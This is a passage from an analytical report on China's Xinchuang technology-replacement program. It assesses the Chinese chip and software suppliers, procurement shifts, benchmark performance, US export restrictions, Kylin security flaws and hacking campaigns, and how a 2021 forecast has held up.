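Kylin is CEC's clearest commercial success in Xinchuang, but CEC's share of that profit is fairly small. China Software includes all of KylinSoft's revenue in its accounts, but it held only about 40 percent of the shares in 2023, and other investors put more money into KylinSoft in 2025. Those outside stakes help explain how China Software could report a pre-tax profit of 274 million yuan for the year and still record a loss for its own shareholders.

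Hygon is much larger and growing faster. Its revenue rose from 6.0 billion yuan in 2023 to 14.4 billion in 2025, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). That revenue includes AI accelerators as well as general-purpose processors, and Hygon credits demand for AI computing for part of the growth. Hygon also sells to internet companies and other private customers, so its revenue does not directly measure its Xinchuang sales.

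The income gives Hygon more to spend on its next processors, and it spent 4.6 billion yuan on research and development in 2025. Phytium is unlisted and has no comparable annual report, but Great Wall, its largest shareholder, cut its own research spending by a fifth in 2024, to 1.2 billion yuan.

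## Does the program work?

The program has done better at changing what public bodies buy and use than at freeing them from foreign technology, and the evidence that it has made them more secure is weak. Purchase figures show what public bodies order, but not what their staff use or how well the products work. Even an office that replaced every foreign brand could still depend on foreign chip technology or be just as easy to hack.

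### Replacement in daily use

Tenders have shifted toward Chinese hardware. Lin (2024), in *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology*, compares two orders from the customs department in Ningbo, an eastern port city. In 2018 the department preferred servers from brands such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with Intel processors. In 2023 it asked for servers from Chinese companies with Huawei chips. Some officials in Beijing also had to replace their foreign-branded PCs with machines from Tongfang, a state-owned manufacturer.

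Security incidents are better evidence of daily use than tenders, because they involve machines that are already running. A December 2025 casebook from KylinSoft's security alliance, which includes nine security companies, describes repairs to two Kylin servers with Loongson-type processors. One ran a government agency's public website and the other ran a company's round-the-clock data-sharing platform, so Chinese systems are used for more than email.

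At least one organization still had Windows computers alongside Xinchuang ones on its internal network when hackers broke in. The QiAnXin Threat Intelligence Center, part of a Chinese security company, describes how the hackers took over a management server and sent malicious updates to both kinds of computer. One case cannot show how common such mixed networks are, but a gradual migration would produce them.

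Official guidance allows partial replacement. According to a UnionTech sales presentation, guidance issued after Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 7 told offices to replace old machines with fully Chinese ones "as far as possible". Where they could not, they were to install a Chinese operating system on the old machine if possible, which would replace Windows but keep the Intel processor.

Microsoft also had a product for offices that stayed with Windows, a Windows 10 edition made for the Chinese government. Dell offered it on several lines of business computers, and an undated Dell support page, *Windows 10 CMIT 政府版(仅限中国)上的较长重新启动时间*, deals with its slow restarts. The edition came from a joint venture between Microsoft and CETC, so one of the main Xinchuang groups was also helping to keep Windows in government offices. The page does not show how many of these machines are still in use.

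The government almost certainly missed its first reported deadline. The timetable reported by the Financial Times required offices to remove 80 percent of their foreign equipment by the end of 2021. *China Tech Decoupled* (2021), by the Hong Kong research company FutureLogic, cites an estimate that only 30 to 40 percent of party and government bodies had moved to Chinese operating systems by then. The estimate counts bodies rather than equipment, and a body that had moved may still have kept some Windows machines, so the shortfall was probably larger than the gap between these figures. Much of the equipment was still foreign in early 2025.

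State-owned companies have until the end of 2027 to replace foreign products. People familiar with their purchasing told Lin that some were delaying the replacement of products essential to their core business because they worried about the stability and performance of Chinese alternatives. The clearest example of a complete migration in Lin's article comes from two private companies, Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, which in 2016 replaced their Oracle databases with OceanBase, a database they had developed themselves.

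### Speed and usability

Phytium's current desktop processor is about a third as fast as a mid-range AMD chip from 2024 on work that uses one core. Geekbench, a test that runs everyday tasks such as opening web pages and displaying PDFs, gives these scores for individual machines, with Geekbench results for the Ryzen 5 9600X and Geekbench results for the other two foreign processors:

| Processor | Cores | One-core score | All-core score |
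|---|---|---|---|
| Phytium D3000 | 8 | 1,088 | 5,415 |
| AMD Ryzen 5 7600 | 6 | 2,859 | 12,996 |
| AMD Ryzen 5 9600X | 6 | 3,227 | 13,740 |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 24 | 3,431 | 26,962 |

The Phytium result comes from a Great Wall computer running Kylin. Users submitted the scores, and the foreign machines ran Windows and slightly different versions of the test, so small differences in score mean little. But a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in set-up. A second D3000 machine on Geekbench, running another Chinese operating system, scored almost the same (1,073 and 5,520).

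For a clerk's work, the one-core score matters more than the eight-core score. In the text-processing part of the test, the D3000 scored 1,082 with one core and only 1,406 with all eight. A machine like this should be fast enough for letters, forms and email, but it has less speed to spare for translating an old Windows program while the program runs, or for opening a very large spreadsheet.

Rival desktop chips have similar problems. Phoronix's *Loongson 3B6000 Benchmarks* (2026) compared Loongson's 12-core desktop processor with current AMD and Intel chips in February. Overall, it ran at about a third of the speed of the six-core Ryzen 5 9600X and beat only the processor in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Tom's Hardware reports that it matched the Ryzen in one image-rendering test and attributes most of the gap to the Loongson chip's low clock speed. TechPowerUp's *Zhaoxin's KX-7000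 8-Core Processor Tested in Detail* describes tests by the Japanese site PC Watch, which compared the KX-7000 with a budget Intel Core i3 from 2017. The Zhaoxin chip won some tests that used all its cores but was slightly less than half as fast on one core.

Huawei's server chips seem closer to foreign chips in performance. In *Huawei's HiSilicon Taishan V120 Server Core Matches Zen 3 Performance*, AleksandarK reports a leaked Geekbench single-core score of 1,527, which is nearly the same as that of a 2021 AMD server processor and 40 percent above Phytium's desktop score. The leak did not identify the processor model, so it is weaker evidence than the Phoronix review, but it fits Xie's finding that better performance helped Huawei win public buyers.

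The best-known description of using Kylin comes from Lin's March 2024 article in the Wall Street Journal. A local official recalled that a Kylin computer in 2016 took an entire day to open and close one spreadsheet. The official compared the latest version with Windows 7, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, and Lin sums it up as "workable if not great". This is one person's opinion, and it must refer to version 10, because KylinSoft did not release version 11 until August 2025.

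Kylin's software range has also grown since then. In 2021, FutureLogic complained that Chinese operating systems were unsatisfactory to use because they lacked applications and services. KylinSoft's long list of compatible products suggests that this is less of a problem now, though the list comes from KylinSoft itself. Chinese business software also has an advantage over foreign products because it often connects to WeChat, the messaging app that many Chinese companies use instead of email.

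Some of the trouble comes from users' inexperience. KylinSoft's troubleshooting guide for customers who bought through central procurement describes a failed installation where the customer had copied the installation file onto a disc instead of burning it as a disc image. The guide also covers computers that return users to the login screen each time they try to log in, a problem less likely to be the customer's fault.

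### Independence from foreign firms

Phytium designs its own processor cores, but it needs permission from Arm, a British company, to use Arm's instruction set, the basic commands the cores carry out. Using this instruction set lets Phytium's chips run the large body of software already written for Arm, but Arm, or a government with power over it, could refuse to license later versions. The D3000 uses version 8, and Arm introduced version 9 in 2021. Phytium can probably keep making version 8 chips for years, but it could fall behind as software makers start to rely on newer commands.

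American export restrictions have been a more immediate problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* added Phytium and six other Chinese organisations to the US export blacklist on 8 April 2021. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, said they had bought American items for activities that supported China's military, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts" or its weapons of mass destruction programs. Since then, anyone supplying Phytium with items covered by US export rules has needed a licence, and the bureau's default is to refuse. The rules also cover some foreign goods and technology, but they do not stop anyone from buying Phytium's processors.

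The listing affected Phytium most through its outside manufacturer. Phytium has no chip factory of its own, and the Washington Post reported that month that Taiwan's TSMC made its chips. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Phytium, according to the South China Morning Post. Phytium still kept launching processors and claimed total sales of more than 10 million by the end of 2024, according to TrendForce's *China's Phytium Hits 10 Million CPU Sales* (2024).

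The manufacturer of the D3000 and S5000C is not publicly known. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is the most likely candidate, but stocks built up before the restrictions may also have helped. Huawei used such a stock for at least one chip. According to 3DTested, the research firm TechInsights took apart the processor from a Huawei Qingyun L540 laptop and concluded that Taiwan's TSMC had made it. TechInsights dated the packaging to late August 2020, two weeks before TSMC lost the legal right to supply Huawei. A new computer with a Chinese processor may thus contain a chip made in Taiwan, from a stock that can't be replenished.

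If Phytium now depends on SMIC, it has to compete with Huawei for production capacity. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei. Sinolytics also describes the government allocating advanced production and giving Huawei priority. The shortage mainly affects AI chips, and an office processor may use an older production line with spare capacity. But a faster Phytium design that needed SMIC's best equipment would probably have to wait.

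Developing a separate instruction set does not solve this. The American rule of April 2021 also covered Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai centre that designs Sunway's processors, although Sunway uses its own instruction set. Chinese designers also rely on foreign software to lay out their chips. FutureLogic reported in 2021 that three foreign suppliers had more than 95 percent of the Chinese market for this software. The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean, spent about $28 million on research and development in 2020, while the American company Synopsys spent $1.28 billion.

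The strongest evidence that Xinchuang has made China's computing more independent is that three processors reached Level III in September 2026 by passing an official test that covers where they are designed and produced. None of the three comes from CEC's side of the program. The examiners have not published the evidence behind their grades, but if they applied the test strictly, foreign governments would find it hard to cut off the supply of these processors.

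CEC itself is under a separate American restriction on investment. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, a US Treasury database, shows that the Treasury listed CEC on 3 June 2021 as a Chinese military-industrial company. Americans have been barred from buying CEC's publicly traded securities since 2 August 2021, and existing holders had until June 2022 to sell. CEC was still on the list in November 2026. The measure does not stop anyone from selling parts to CEC or buying its computers. Because CEC is wholly state-owned and has no publicly traded shares of its own, the restriction probably matters much less to Xinchuang than the export listing of Phytium.

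### Security

Replacing a foreign supplier reduces some risks. The US government cannot order KylinSoft to stop sending updates, and it would find it harder to put a backdoor in Kylin than in an American product. Snowden's disclosures and the ZTE case had raised these worries. But a Chinese product can have just as many bugs for attackers to exploit as a foreign one.

Kylin inherits many of its flaws from the international open-source software it is built on. The 2025 casebook covers flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, as well as in the remote-login program OpenSSH and the document-processing program Ghostscript. On the government website server, technicians showed that a specially prepared document could make Ghostscript write a file into a protected part of the system. After they installed KylinSoft's corrected version, the attack no longer worked.

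KylinSoft has added flaws of its own. Kylin's update installer had a flaw, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker run commands on the computer. The flaw became public in March 2023, and a year later a security team found the old version still running on an internet company's server. Researchers found a similar flaw in the same program, and KylinSoft did not respond to an early warning about it, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-7093*.

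Late patching may be a bigger problem than the number of flaws. Topsec, a security company in the casebook, advises customers to install fixes within 72 hours of release, but in June 2025 it found Kylin servers that still had an OpenSSH flaw from 2023 with a severity score of 9.8. The casebook is a selection of instructive cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common such delays are. It does show that KylinSoft now has a more organised system for publishing and testing fixes than its silence over the earlier warning would suggest.

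*Patch2QL* (2024), which searched the kernels of three Linux distributions for copies of known flaws, found that each distribution's patching policy strongly affected its security. openEuler, the system that Huawei started, consistently adopted fixes from the wider Linux community. The study also warns that a vendor that writes its own fix first may bring the flaw back if that fix later conflicts with the community's version. Chinese vendors therefore have a security reason to keep following the community's work, even if they want to be independent of foreign programmers.

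Hackers already target Xinchuang computers. Since 2022, QiAnXin has tracked attacks by OceanLotus, a hacking group that security researchers commonly link to Vietnam. The group emails attachments that look like official documents. In mid-2025 it exploited an e-book reader flaw that had been public since January 2024. It also altered three bytes at the start of its malicious program so that Xinchuang machines would run it but ordinary Linux computers would reject it.

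The same group carried out the attack on the mixed network. QiAnXin calls it the first known supply-chain attack on Xinchuang computers, meaning one that reaches users through software they trust. The hackers failed to guess the management server's password but got in about a month later, probably through an unknown flaw. QiAnXin sells security software and so has an interest in publicising such threats, but its description is detailed enough for other specialists to check.

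According to QiAnXin, OceanLotus cannot tell which offices have switched to Xinchuang machines, so it has to send large numbers of emails and see which ones work. This gives those offices a small advantage for now, but it will fade as the machines become more common. Isolated incidents cannot show whether offices with Kylin suffer fewer break-ins than offices with Windows.

### Does protected demand help or shelter suppliers?

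Supporters of the purchasing rules argue that Chinese suppliers need customers before they can make good products. Xie writes that guaranteed demand lets them expand production, pay for research and improve their products without competing directly with Intel and AMD. Han Lin, China head of the Asia Group consultancy, told the Wall Street Journal that software needs "continuous feedback from users" to grow. Kylin's progress from the day-long spreadsheet of 2016 to something like Windows 7 in 2024 fits this argument.

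The case against the program is that suppliers with guaranteed customers can sell weak products. State companies have bought more Chinese brands even where they were worse than the foreign products, according to the Wall Street Journal's review of procurement documents. The state-owned manufacturers that typically assemble the servers sell very little abroad, so they face little pressure from foreign customers either. China also gained more than 20,000 semiconductor companies in 2020 alone, and FutureLogic feared a repeat of the overinvestment in solar panels.

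Chinese suppliers still have to compete with one another, however. A buyer who must choose a Chinese processor can still reject a slow one. Phytium had protected demand from the start but lost ground to Huawei and Hygon, and CEC's listed computer and software companies lost money. Phytium's decline shows that the rules don't guarantee success for every approved supplier, but it doesn't prove that competition works, because American restrictions also held the company back.

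The most successful companies also have customers outside the state. Hygon's revenue rose 66.5 percent in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%* attributes this to demand for AI and Chinese computing chips. OceanBase had to work for Alibaba's own business before banks began to buy it. Protected orders can keep a supplier in business while it learns, but these cases suggest that demanding private customers do more to improve the product.

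Competition also creates compatibility problems. FutureLogic complained that many small regional suppliers made chips, operating systems and applications that did not work well together. Developers then spend time on compatibility instead of improving their software. A single national platform would reduce that work, but it would also remove much of the remaining pressure to improve.

### How the 2021 forecast has held up

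FutureLogic predicted in November 2021 that China would replace foreign technology selectively and that some fields would take decades. It expected reasonable progress within ten years in computers, servers, cloud computing and security software, but expected chip manufacturing, chip design software, operating systems and applications to take much longer.

FutureLogic was right about databases, which it already considered a success. Chinese companies had 47.4 percent of China's database market when it wrote, and Lin cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that their share passed half in 2022. Public-sector desktops have also switched quickly to Chinese processors, which were in 61 percent of purchases in 2025. But Xie gives Chinese processors a much lower share of China's whole processor market, which fits FutureLogic's view that change would be confined to certain sectors.

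Manufacturing has also gone roughly as FutureLogic expected when it put Chinese chip factories at least two generations behind the leaders. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's improved 7-nanometre process was still well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025). Smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same space. TSMC had been making 5-nanometre chips since 2020.

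AI chips are the strongest sign that replacement can go faster. Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million AI cards, or 41 percent of their home market, according to IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. A survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, also concluded that the replacement of foreign AI chips "is making progress". American export controls helped by keeping many competing products out of China, so these sales are not a straightforward measure of quality. They are also weak evidence of progress in office computers.

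The September 2026 Level III approvals are harder to reconcile with a wait of decades. FutureLogic thought that instruction sets like Loongson's were at a very early stage, but within five years state examiners had given their highest grade to processors that use one. Loongson's desktop chips are still far slower than AMD's. "Decades" now looks too pessimistic for computers used to write letters and fill in forms, but it may still be right for the fastest processors and the factories that make them.
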